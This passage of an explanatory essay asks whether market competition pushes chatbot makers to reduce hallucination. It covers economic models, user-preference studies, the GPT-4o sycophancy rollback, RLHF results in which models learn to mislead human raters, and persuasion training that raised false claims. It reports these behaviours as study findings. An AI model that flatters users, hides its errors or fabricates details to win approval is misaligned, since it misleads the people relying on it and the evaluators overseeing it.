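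Customers also leave for reasons other than errors, such as price or their employer switching products, which weakens the optimist's argument. Suppose such reasons remove 1% of each seller's customers per answer. The careful seller then ends up 3.7 times as large as the careless one if customers notice every error, and 1.7 times as large if they notice one in ten. If they notice one in a hundred, the careful seller ends up only 8% larger, a gap the careless seller could close with slightly better advertising.

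### Which errors customers punish

So far we have assumed, unrealistically, that customers are equally likely to notice any error. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are false. Half of these contain an error that is easy to check, such as a dead link, which customers notice 80% of the time. The other half contain an error that is hard to check, such as a subtle misreading of a study, which they notice 2% of the time. Customers then notice errors in 4.1% of all answers. The table compares ways a developer could respond.

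| Developer's action | False answers | Noticed-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 4.1% |
| Remove the easily checked errors | 5% | 0.1% |
| Remove the hard-to-check errors | 5% | 4.0% |
| Halve the chance that customers notice an error | 10% | 2.05% |

Removing the easily checked errors cuts noticed errors by 98% but total errors by only half. Customers then notice a false answer once in a thousand answers, even though one in twenty is false, so the developer seems to them to have almost solved hallucination.

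Removing the hard-to-check errors would spare users as many false answers as removing the easily checked ones, and probably more harm, since people can correct the errors they notice. But it would reduce noticed errors by only about 2%. A developer that could fund only one of these projects, and was guided by its customers' reactions, would choose the easily checked errors. After that, customers' complaints would give it almost no reason to start on the rest.

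The last row of the table is the most troubling, because halving the chance that customers notice an error helps the developer as much as halving the number of errors of each kind, and may well cost less. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people trust answers more without helping them tell right from wrong, which suggests one way that customers could come to notice fewer errors. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a developer that compares two versions of a chatbot by counting complaints can't tell whether the one with fewer complaints makes fewer errors or just makes them harder to notice.

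Sellers of language models could also profit from what users can't see in areas other than accuracy, such as billing. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that a provider who charges by the token (a word or piece of a word) could bill "Damascus" as four tokens when the model produced it as two, and the user couldn't prove the overcharge.

A careful seller has a reason to make checking easier, for instance by linking each claim to its source. When customers are more likely to notice errors, they can trust the seller at a lower profit margin, so it could charge less for the same care. But if links raise the chance of noticing a hard-to-check error from 0.02 to 0.2, the rate of noticed errors immediately rises from 4.1% to 5%, and the chatbot seems to have got worse. The seller benefits only once customers understand that a seller who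 invites checking has fewer errors to hide.

### Economic models of AI markets

Economists have begun to model AI markets, and their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about what buyers can see.

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, reach the most encouraging result. They consider services that buy answers from a language model, check them and resell them. Users know which language model a service uses and how often it hallucinates, but can't see how much checking the service does. They always notice when they get a hallucination, and they leave after the first. The lowest price that keeps a service checking is therefore given by the margin condition above with d equal to 1. If services place no value on the future, they do no checking and compete only on price and on which language model they buy. If they value it enough, they check,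 and they check more thoroughly when more of their users have a lot at stake. Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that fields such as law and medicine will get more heavily verified and more expensive AI.

In the paper's worked example, a low-stakes user gains 1 from a right answer and loses 1.5 from a hallucination, while a high-stakes user gains 3 and loses 10. The cheaper of two language models hallucinates in 20% of answers before any checking. As the share of high-stakes users rises, services check more. Because one service has to suit both groups, checking increases only up to about the point where low-stakes users would stop buying. The paper says the hallucination rate falls below 2% at this point, but its formula gives about 5%.

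Under the same formulas, if users notice only one hallucination in ten, the price would have to rise from about 0.87 to 2.40 to keep a service doing that much checking. Even high-stakes users wouldn't pay that, because the service is worth only about 2.35 to them. With the cheaper language model, the most checking that low-stakes users would pay for leaves about 11.5% of answers false. With the more expensive model, which hallucinates in 13% of unchecked answers, this falls to between 9% and 10%. So the encouraging result in Iyidogan and Ozkes depends on users seeing every hallucination, and it is weakest for the legal and medical questions that non-experts can't judge.

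Zhang and colleagues start near the opposite extreme. In their model, two firms each choose between an unreliable technology and a reliable one, which is slower, costs more per user and needs an upfront investment. A reliable firm can buy truthful certification, but only some users understand it. The others ignore reliability when they choose a product, although they benefit from it if they happen to pick the reliable one.

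Suppose reliability is worth 10 to every user, the reliable product's slowness reduces that value by 2, and 15% of users understand the certificate. The reliable product is better than its rival by 8, but users on average see it as worse by 0.5 (0.15 × 10 − 2 = −0.5). Its maker would have to undercut the unreliable firm to win half the market, despite having higher costs. Spending more on certification would help, up to the point where the extra customers no longer pay for it.

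In some cases neither firm invests in reliability, even though users and firms together would be better off if one did. The paper calls this a "quality trap". The firms have no shared interest in escaping it, because if both become reliable, neither takes customers from the other and each is poorer by the cost of the investment. More competition may not help either, because firms may compete harder on speed and price, which users can see.

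The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that users who can't read a certificate draw no conclusions from it. In the classic theory of disclosure, buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news, so every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose its quality. A chatbot user who doesn't understand a certificate might still wonder why one company has none, or copy a friend who knows more. The second assumption is that the firms compete only once, so neither can build a reputation. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that users get little clear feedback about AI errors. That is reasonable, but it means they assume that reputation is weak rather than derive it. Their paper describes a market with very low detection, so we can't learn from it how low detection has to be before the market is trapped at low quality.

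Better detection wouldn't guarantee that greater accuracy raises a firm's revenue. In *Pricing AI Model Accuracy*, Kumar (2025) models two firms whose error rates are fully known to consumers, and finds that a firm can still lose revenue by making fewer errors. The firms make both false positives and false negatives, which for a chatbot correspond roughly to hallucinations and needless refusals to answer. Consumers differ in which kind of error bothers them more, and each buys from the firm whose combination of errors and price suits them best.

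One of the paper's examples can be applied to two chatbots, one bold and one cautious. The bold one hallucinates on 20% of questions and needlessly refuses 20%, while the cautious one hallucinates on 10% and needlessly refuses 30%. Under Kumar's formulas, they charge the same price and split the market. Cutting the bold chatbot's hallucinations to 15% would then lower its firm's revenue by 7%, while cutting its needless refusals to 15% instead would raise revenue by 42%.

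The loss comes from price competition. If the bold firm hallucinates less, it becomes more like its rival, so customers have less reason to prefer either firm and both have to lower their prices. The bold firm gains some customers, but not enough to make up for the lower price. If it refuses less instead, it becomes more distinctive and can charge its keenest customers more. The cautious firm becomes more distinctive by hallucinating less, so it gains revenue by cutting its already low hallucination rate further, while the bold firm's high rate does not change.

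Kumar's result requires customers with opposed tastes who must buy from one of exactly two firms. Its simplest form omits the cost of making improvements, but including that cost only makes improvement less attractive. A third company could overturn the result by offering few errors of both kinds, and the AI industry has more than two companies. Poor detection is one reason competition might fail to reduce hallucination, but Kumar's case, unlike the other two, adds that even if users could detect errors well, each company could still specialise in customers who don't much mind the kind it makes.

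### A market for lemons in the laboratory

Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose between AI systems when some of them are bad. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 yes-or-no decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were "lemons", which were right only 15% of the time. The rest were right 90% of the time. Each right decision earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

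The groups also differed in what they could see. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they saw each system's test accuracy. Every good system scored well, but so did a third of the lemons, because the test didn't reveal their poor training data. With full disclosure, participants also saw a rating of the training data, which identified every lemon. The researchers used full disclosure as a benchmark and ran it only with nine lemons and 30 people. Each of the other groups had 50 people.

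People relied on AI less when there were more lemons, but they didn't adjust nearly enough. Across the groups with no or partial disclosure, they delegated 60% of decisions to AI with three lemons in the pool, 48% with six and 33% with nine. Picking at random from a pool with nine lemons gives a right answer only 22.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates barely improved over the 30 rounds.

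Partial disclosure didn't change how often people used AI, but it did help them choose. They got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten with three lemons in the pool, and 0.8 more with six. With nine, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The label also became less informative as the number of lemons rose. Among systems with high scores, one in eight was a lemon when the pool had three lemons, one in three when it had six, and three in four when it had nine.

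Full disclosure helped much more, adding about three right decisions in ten compared with no disclosure. Even so, people handed over only 58% of decisions when they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than if they had always used it. Participants may have overrated their own judgement or wanted to stay in control.

The result depends heavily on the researchers replacing the pool of systems after every decision, which doesn't happen in real markets. Participants could learn how common lemons were, but they couldn't return to a good system or avoid a bad one they had already used, so no system could earn a reputation. Prices and quality were also fixed. The experiment therefore tests how Akerlof's buyers behave, but leaves out the threat of losing repeat business that disciplines sellers in Klein and Leffler. It can't show whether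 competition would have improved the systems.

In another respect, the participants' task was easier than that of chatbot users. They learned after every decision whether it was right, so their detection probability was 1. They still learned poorly, which suggests that people who get such feedback rarely and late may also do so, although the constant reshuffling may have discouraged participants from trying.

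Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, let buyers recognise sellers, but the buyers and sellers were all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each simulated market, four sellers offered to fix four buyers' problems and could cheat by using a cheap treatment that didn't always work or by overcharging. Over 16 rounds, letting buyers recognise individual sellers often reduced such cheating slightly, but it increased unnecessary treatment and had no consistent effect on overall welfare. Unless the researchers instructed the sellers to care about others, fraud persisted, and buyers kept coming back because prices were low.

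The simulation wasn't about hallucination, and its design weakened the effect of reputation. Everyone knew which round was the last, so sellers had no reason to behave well in that round and less reason in the one before. Buyers also learned only from their own dealings and couldn't warn each other. Reputation had a more dependable effect in comparable experiments with people, so GPT-5.1's tendency to favor low prices may not carry over to human customers.

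## What users reward when they cannot see errors

Users who can't tell whether a chatbot's answers are true have to judge it by features they can see, such as price, speed, length, fluency, confident tone, cited sources and agreement with their own views. If these features correlated closely with accuracy, companies that competed on them would reduce hallucination even if nobody noticed an error.

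Faster answers are often less accurate. Looking up a source or checking a calculation takes time, so a developer can make the same model faster by having it check less. Price is a weak guide to accuracy. Larger models tend to know more and cost more to run, but a high price can also pay for advertising, and many people use free versions.

A confident tone is an unreliable guide to accuracy because models can sound confident even when they are likely to be wrong. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted an answer less when it included "I am not sure." A developer who adds such warnings therefore loses some trust immediately, while users benefit only if the warnings appear on answers that are likely to be wrong. The experiments measured belief in single answers, so they don't show whether people would stop using a model that hedged.

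### Fluency, length and citations

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 questions to each of four early chatbots that searched the web and cited their sources. Paid raters scored how fluent and how useful each answer seemed before checking its citations against the cited pages.

| System | Statements fully supported by citations | Citations that support their statement | Fluency (out of 5) | Usefulness (out of 5) |
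|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.59 | 4.62 |

YouChat seemed the most fluent and useful, although its citations fully supported only one statement in nine. Across the four systems, the correlation between usefulness and the share of citations that supported their statement was −0.96. But this is a very small sample, and the systems' usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3 points.

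The raters may also have had good reasons for their scores. Bing Chat often copied text from the pages it cited, so its citations were sound even when the text didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution. Raters could reasonably give such an answer a low score. An unsupported statement can also be true, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were true. The study suggests that an answer can be full of unsupported claims and still look excellent, but it gives little reason to think that people like such claims.

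*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides much more data on newer systems. The researchers ran a website where visitors asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and voted for the answer they preferred. In seven weeks from March 2025, they collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. They estimated how strongly each visible feature of an answer correlated with winning, controlling for differences between the models.

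Longer answers won more often (coefficient 0.33), and so did answers with more citations (0.21). In the usual form of this statistical model, an answer one unit longer on the study's normalised scale would beat an otherwise equal one about 58% of the time, and one more unit of citations would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. The preference for length was less than half as strong on simple factual questions.

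A language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Voters apparently gave nearly as much credit for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may also be more thorough in ways that voters valued. Still, few voters can have opened the sources and penalised answers for citations that didn't support the claim.

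Some results are more encouraging. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, won more votes even though they cited fewer sources than comparable models. The researchers think these models filtered out irrelevant pages. Separately, Miroyan and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, and hid the citations. Voters had no clear overall preference, but they favoured the search version on factual questions.

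These voters saw no citations, so they must have been responding to the text itself. The researchers found that the search version typically gave precise figures, dates and names. Voters may have recognised better information, or they may merely have liked detail, which looks just as precise when it is made up.

### Agreement

Agreeing with a user is accurate only when the user is right. If someone asks why a drug is safe in pregnancy and the drug isn't safe, an answer that agrees with them is false. Research on agreement with users is therefore relevant to hallucination, even when the questions studied have no factual answer.

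Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat.

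In both experiments, people rated the agreeable AI's responses about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also rated it more capable and reliable, by 6% in the first experiment and 8% in the second. Participants who had chatted with the agreeable version were about as likely as the others to describe the AI as objective or fair. They seem to have taken agreement as a sign of good judgement, rather than knowingly choosing flattery.

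The live experiment exaggerates the choice companies face, though. The researchers told the less agreeable version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and most honest advisers would be gentler. People prefer approval to condemnation, but their preference may be weaker when the alternative is a tactful correction. Cheng and colleagues also relied on what participants said they intended to do, and didn't track which chatbot they went back to.

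### From preference to training

People's taste for long or agreeable answers influences which chatbot they choose. Developers also collect people's preferences and train models on them, so a model's answers can become longer or more agreeable before any customer switches.

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers to the same question. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If raters tend to choose longer answers, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the language model learns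 to write longer answers.

When raters miss errors, guessing can score better than abstaining. Suppose a rater gives 1 to an answer that seems right, −1 to an answer they catch being wrong, and 0 to an abstention. If the rater catches wrong answers with probability *d*, a wrong answer scores (1 − *d*) − *d*, or 1 − 2*d*, on average. This is above 0 whenever *d* is below 0.5, so training would favour even a guess that was certain to be wrong over an abstention. Harsher penalties lower this threshold, but they work only if raters catch enough errors. If a caught error scores −4, the threshold is 0.2.

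Training on ratings could also reduce *d* itself, by favouring errors that are harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked people to judge the results, gave them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and paid them more for correct judgements.

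The training barely improved the models' correctness. But among answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the question task and from 47% to 70% in another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence, and broken programs were more likely to pass the simple tests people wrote to check them.

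These figures are no longer safe to rely on. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and attributed much of the result to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive still seems real, as the arithmetic suggests, but Wen's experiments are poor evidence of how strongly it affects models in ordinary training.

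Training after the first stage can also make models more truthful by reducing guessing. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* points out that a model first learns by predicting text, which rewards a guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Companies then train the model to guess less and release it once the amount of guessing is "acceptable". The post does not specify who decides what is acceptable, and a company guided by users' complaints could stop this training too early.

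### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT in 2025 gave the public a rare view of a company weighing user approval against other evidence. OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

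OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experts try the model, and gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares the new version with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some of the experts said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because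 of the users' approval, despite the experts' unease.

OpenAI says that by the Sunday after the release, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

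The episode supports the pessimist's claim that user approval can make a model worse. But the company also reversed the change within days, with some damage to its reputation, which is roughly what the optimist would predict. Unlike hallucination, flattery is easy to see, and anyone could recognise the fault by reading a few absurdly admiring replies. If the update had instead made ChatGPT invent slightly more dates, users in the A/B test would probably have missed that too, and it is much less clear that anyone would have found out over a weekend.

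In its account, OpenAI also said that it had tests for hallucination at the time, but had used them more to track progress than to block a release. It promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a release in future, even when A/B tests looked good. A company needs a rule like that because its users' approval isn't enough to prevent hallucination.

### Models trained to win an audience

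In the GPT-4o case, user feedback was one signal among many. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when an audience's approval is the only goal. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, write product advertisements, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between pairs of messages. The researchers trained each model on the winning messages, using two methods, and had GPT-4o check the trained models' messages against the original product description, biography or article.

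False claims became more common in ten of the twelve combinations of model, task and training method, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. The table gives the share of messages containing false claims, with a range where the two training methods gave different results.

| Task | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 0.9% | 1.3–1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4–2.6% |
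| Election statements | 5.7% | 7.0–7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | 1.7% | 4.0–4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5–6.6% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from the social media task, where Qwen's rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. On the same task, Llama made fewer false claims after training yet won more often. Qwen's advertisements became more misleading but hardly more successful. So false claims weren't necessary for winning and didn't reliably help.

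After training, one advertisement described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated audience chose without seeing the original documents, so it couldn't check for invented details. In that respect the experiment resembles a chatbot market where almost nobody notices errors. But advertisements are supposed to persuade, and people asking a chatbot for facts would probably reward different things. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing to humans, but it doesn't show that the false claims were the reason.

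### Would users leave a model that often abstains?

Users who can't detect a model's errors can still see when it declines to answer. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that OpenAI's remedy for hallucination, having a model abstain when it is unsure, would ruin ChatGPT. He wrote that users accustomed to confident answers would quickly abandon it if it replied "I don't know" to 30% of questions.

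The 30% figure is an assumption that Xing calls conservative. He bases it on OpenAI's analysis of uncertain facts in training data, which does not measure how often a chatbot would need to abstain in daily use. He also predicts that users would leave, but gives no figure. His evidence for this prediction is an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with readings marked as uncertain than with confident ones, even when the confident ones turned out to be wrong. The comparison is suggestive, but someone glancing at an air-quality display has less reason to persist than someone who needs help with a contract.

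An abstention rate of 30% looks high for the questions people ask. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, but only 19% of the prompts on the Search Arena site were simple factual look-ups. If a model abstained on 52% of those and answered everything else, it would abstain on about 10% of prompts. The other prompts contain factual questions too, but a model asked to compare two phones can leave out a detail it doesn't know instead of refusing the whole request. Models can also offer a guess with a warning, which disappoints users less than a bare "I don't know".

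Products that often abstain have had a mixed reception, and none of them clearly shows how users react to abstention itself. In the study by Liu and colleagues, NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of the questions, while the other three systems answered almost all of them. Raters still found the answers NeevaAI gave more useful than Bing Chat's. But NeevaAI displayed its answers above ordinary search results, so users still had a page of links when it abstained. Abstaining in a chat window with nothing else to show might annoy people more.

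When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and it soon restored the older model for paying customers. The best-known complaints were about losing GPT-4o's warmer manner, not about hearing "I don't know" too often. This is weak evidence against Xing, because the new models differed in many ways and ChatGPT didn't start abstaining on nearly a third of questions. Xing is probably right that abstention loses a company some customers. Whether it would lose many depends on how often the model abstains, what else it offers when it does, and whether a rival offers a confident guess.

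### Whether users can act on accuracy

Even users who care about accuracy, and can judge it, may not change chatbots. If someone asks 20 questions a week and a rival would cut the error rate from 4% to 2%, switching would spare them about 21 false answers a year. But if they notice only one false answer in ten, they would see a difference of about two. They could easily decide that this isn't worth an hour of moving saved instructions and getting used to a new product. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations are harder to leave, because a new one starts without that history.

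People often use a model they didn't choose. In May 2024, Google began placing AI-written summaries above some search results in the United States. Anyone who wanted a more accurate summary would have had to change search engines. Defaults are valuable because most people keep them. Evidence in the US government's antitrust case showed that Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. Neeva closed its search engine in 2023, and its founders said that persuading people to pay had been easier than getting them to try a new search engine.

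Chatbots are easier to try than many products. Several have free versions, and someone who doubts an answer can put the same question to another chatbot in a minute. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Competition therefore gives people alternatives and can also help them detect errors, provided that the rival models don't make the same mistake and that people bother to ask twice.

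The antitrust campaigner Max von Thun blames market concentration in his Project Syndicate article *Monopolies Are to Blame for Generative AI’s Hallucinations*. He accuses the big technology firms of colluding, and of rushing unsafe products to market to entrench their dominance and convince investors that they aren't falling behind. The Google summaries support his argument, since a company with a dominant search engine could give users an unreliable new feature with little risk of losing them.

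His argument works less well for the models themselves. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are releasing new models within months of one another, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek offer models that anyone can download. The rush he describes is also partly a result of rivalry, because a company without competitors has no reason to fear falling behind. Breaking up the largest firms might give people more freedom to choose a default, which would help those who can recognise a more accurate model. The additional companies would still compete for everyone else by offering the same fluent, well-cited and agreeable answers.

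## How developers respond, and whether hallucination can be eliminated

If customers do notice errors, and a developer loses enough money to want a fix, what it can do depends on why models hallucinate. The best-known account is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of research that OpenAI released in 2025. It traces hallucination to two stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which by itself produces false statements about rare facts. Later training could remove many of these, but developers judge the results with tests that reward guessing.

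### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a training text contains 100 statements of people's birthdays. Eighty repeat the birthdays of a few celebrities, and the other 20 are each about a person mentioned nowhere else. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would belong to people who don't appear in the training text. A pretrained model imitates its training text, where writers state birthdays without hedging, so it will produce dates for these people too, even though only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person.

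Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of the *N* training statements that are the only one about their subject, and *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, *δ*, measures one kind of miscalibration, and is close to zero when the model gives likely-looking answers about as often as the training text does. With 100 million statements, *s* at 20%, 364 wrong dates and *δ* at zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. (With only 100 statements the third term is so large that the bound is useless.)

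The result applies to facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing other people's doesn't help. It doesn't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear in several places. Kalai's team attributes this to models representing references poorly.

Most importantly for a developer, the bound is weak when *δ* is large. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question about a birthday would never be wrong, even though it would be badly calibrated in this sense. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, but later training doesn't have to keep it there.

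### Why tests reward guessing

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right. The researchers examined ten influential tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth seemed to give it less credit than a passable answer containing a hallucination. A developer that compares training methods by these scores will tend to reject methods that teach models to abstain.

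A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering with confidence *p* earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, the tester therefore sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3. A model that is 60% sure then expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, and one that is 90% sure expects to gain 0.6. (OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which is a misprint.)

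The penalty for a wrong answer is 9 at *t* = 0.9 and 99 at *t* = 0.99. Even at the higher penalty, a model should give answers that have almost a 1% chance of being wrong. Under any finite penalty, answering is still better than abstaining when the model is close enough to certain. Better scoring can therefore make hallucination rare, but it can't by itself eliminate hallucination in a model that is never quite certain.

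Testers have long used penalties. Kalai's team proposes adding an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question. Without it, the question doesn't indicate whether a model should guess. When the researchers left the rule out, OpenAI's cautious GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA questions right, compared with 20.6% for o4-mini. When they told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than o4-mini, with 21.8% compared with 20.2%.

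The researchers also tested whether scoring affects the appeal of a fix. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and compare the answers, and the system abstained if they were inconsistent. The table shows the results without a stated rule (the error rates are derived from the published scores).

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
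| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

GPT-5 lost 7 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 30 wrong ones. Most people would prefer that result, but a developer ranked on accuracy would see only the loss. With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers changed the procedure there to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

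The experiment shows that open rubrics would stop penalizing this fix, but not whether developers would then adopt it. Kalai's team also concedes that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a model could learn to be careful when a rubric requires it and keep guessing otherwise.

Adoption of open rubrics seems limited. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models questions with stated penalties, in one case 100 points for a wrong answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducted 4 points for each wrong answer from commercial document-search products, but deliberately did not disclose the penalty to them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) lists several recent efforts to credit abstention, but finds that the dominant tests still give it no credit. The four tests it examines date from 2019 to 2021, so they are a poor guide to what developers compete on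 now, but the newer tests in the *Nature* paper mostly score abstention the same way.

### Three claims about inevitability

People who call hallucination inevitable may mean any of three claims. There is good evidence for the first, that pretrained models err on rare facts. The second, that no system can know everything, is true. The third, that every system must state falsehoods, is false, because a system can abstain when it doesn't know. OpenAI's preprint gives the counterexample of a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates, but it is useless for nearly everything people ask chatbots.

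Some proofs that hallucination is inevitable leave out the option of declining to answer. A well-known argument by Xu and colleagues is that for any language model there is some possible world in which it makes infinitely many errors. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that a model could avoid many of these errors by saying "I don't know". It also describes a proof that enough good training data and suitable methods can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. The two proofs are compatible because infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of all possible answers.

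Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers programs that may abstain and describes a limit on them in one kind of case. The case involves a consistent formal theory of arithmetic whose axioms a computer can list, and which is strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, so it neither proves nor refutes some statements. Imamura points out that no program that always finishes can answer yes to every statement the theory proves and no to every statement it refutes, even if it may abstain on the rest. If one could, the statements it answered yes to would form a computable set containing everything provable and nothing refutable, and logicians have known since the 1950s that no such set exists.

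So a program that always finishes and never gives a wrong answer must abstain on some statements that the theory settles. It could search through all possible proofs, but for an unsettled statement the search would never end, and there is no general rule for when to stop. The theorem doesn't apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with only addition, where a program can settle every statement. It also concerns the worst case, and Imamura says it gives no estimate of how often real chatbots hallucinate.

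In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) treats the parts of a model as bidders competing to shape an answer. He proves that when the parts contest a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can simultaneously be truthful, avoid adding unsupported confidence, use every relevant part and give the best available answer. The answer itself may still be true, so despite the paper's title, the proof doesn't establish that every system must state falsehoods.

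### What reduction costs

Developers can reduce hallucination in several ways without eliminating it. The most obvious is to have the model look up facts that appeared once or never in its training data. But search can't find what nobody has published, and an answer that matches a false source is also false. A model also has to recognise when a search has failed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) argues that the usual training reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, doesn't teach search systems to do this because it rewards guessing, as accuracy tests do.

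Developers can also use retrieved documents to grade a model's answers during training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) did this and gave full credit for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. On the questions the trained model still answered, its accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on a test of general knowledge and from 49.4% to 60.9% on a test of graduate-level science. Despite this large gain, most of its answers on the general-knowledge test were still wrong.

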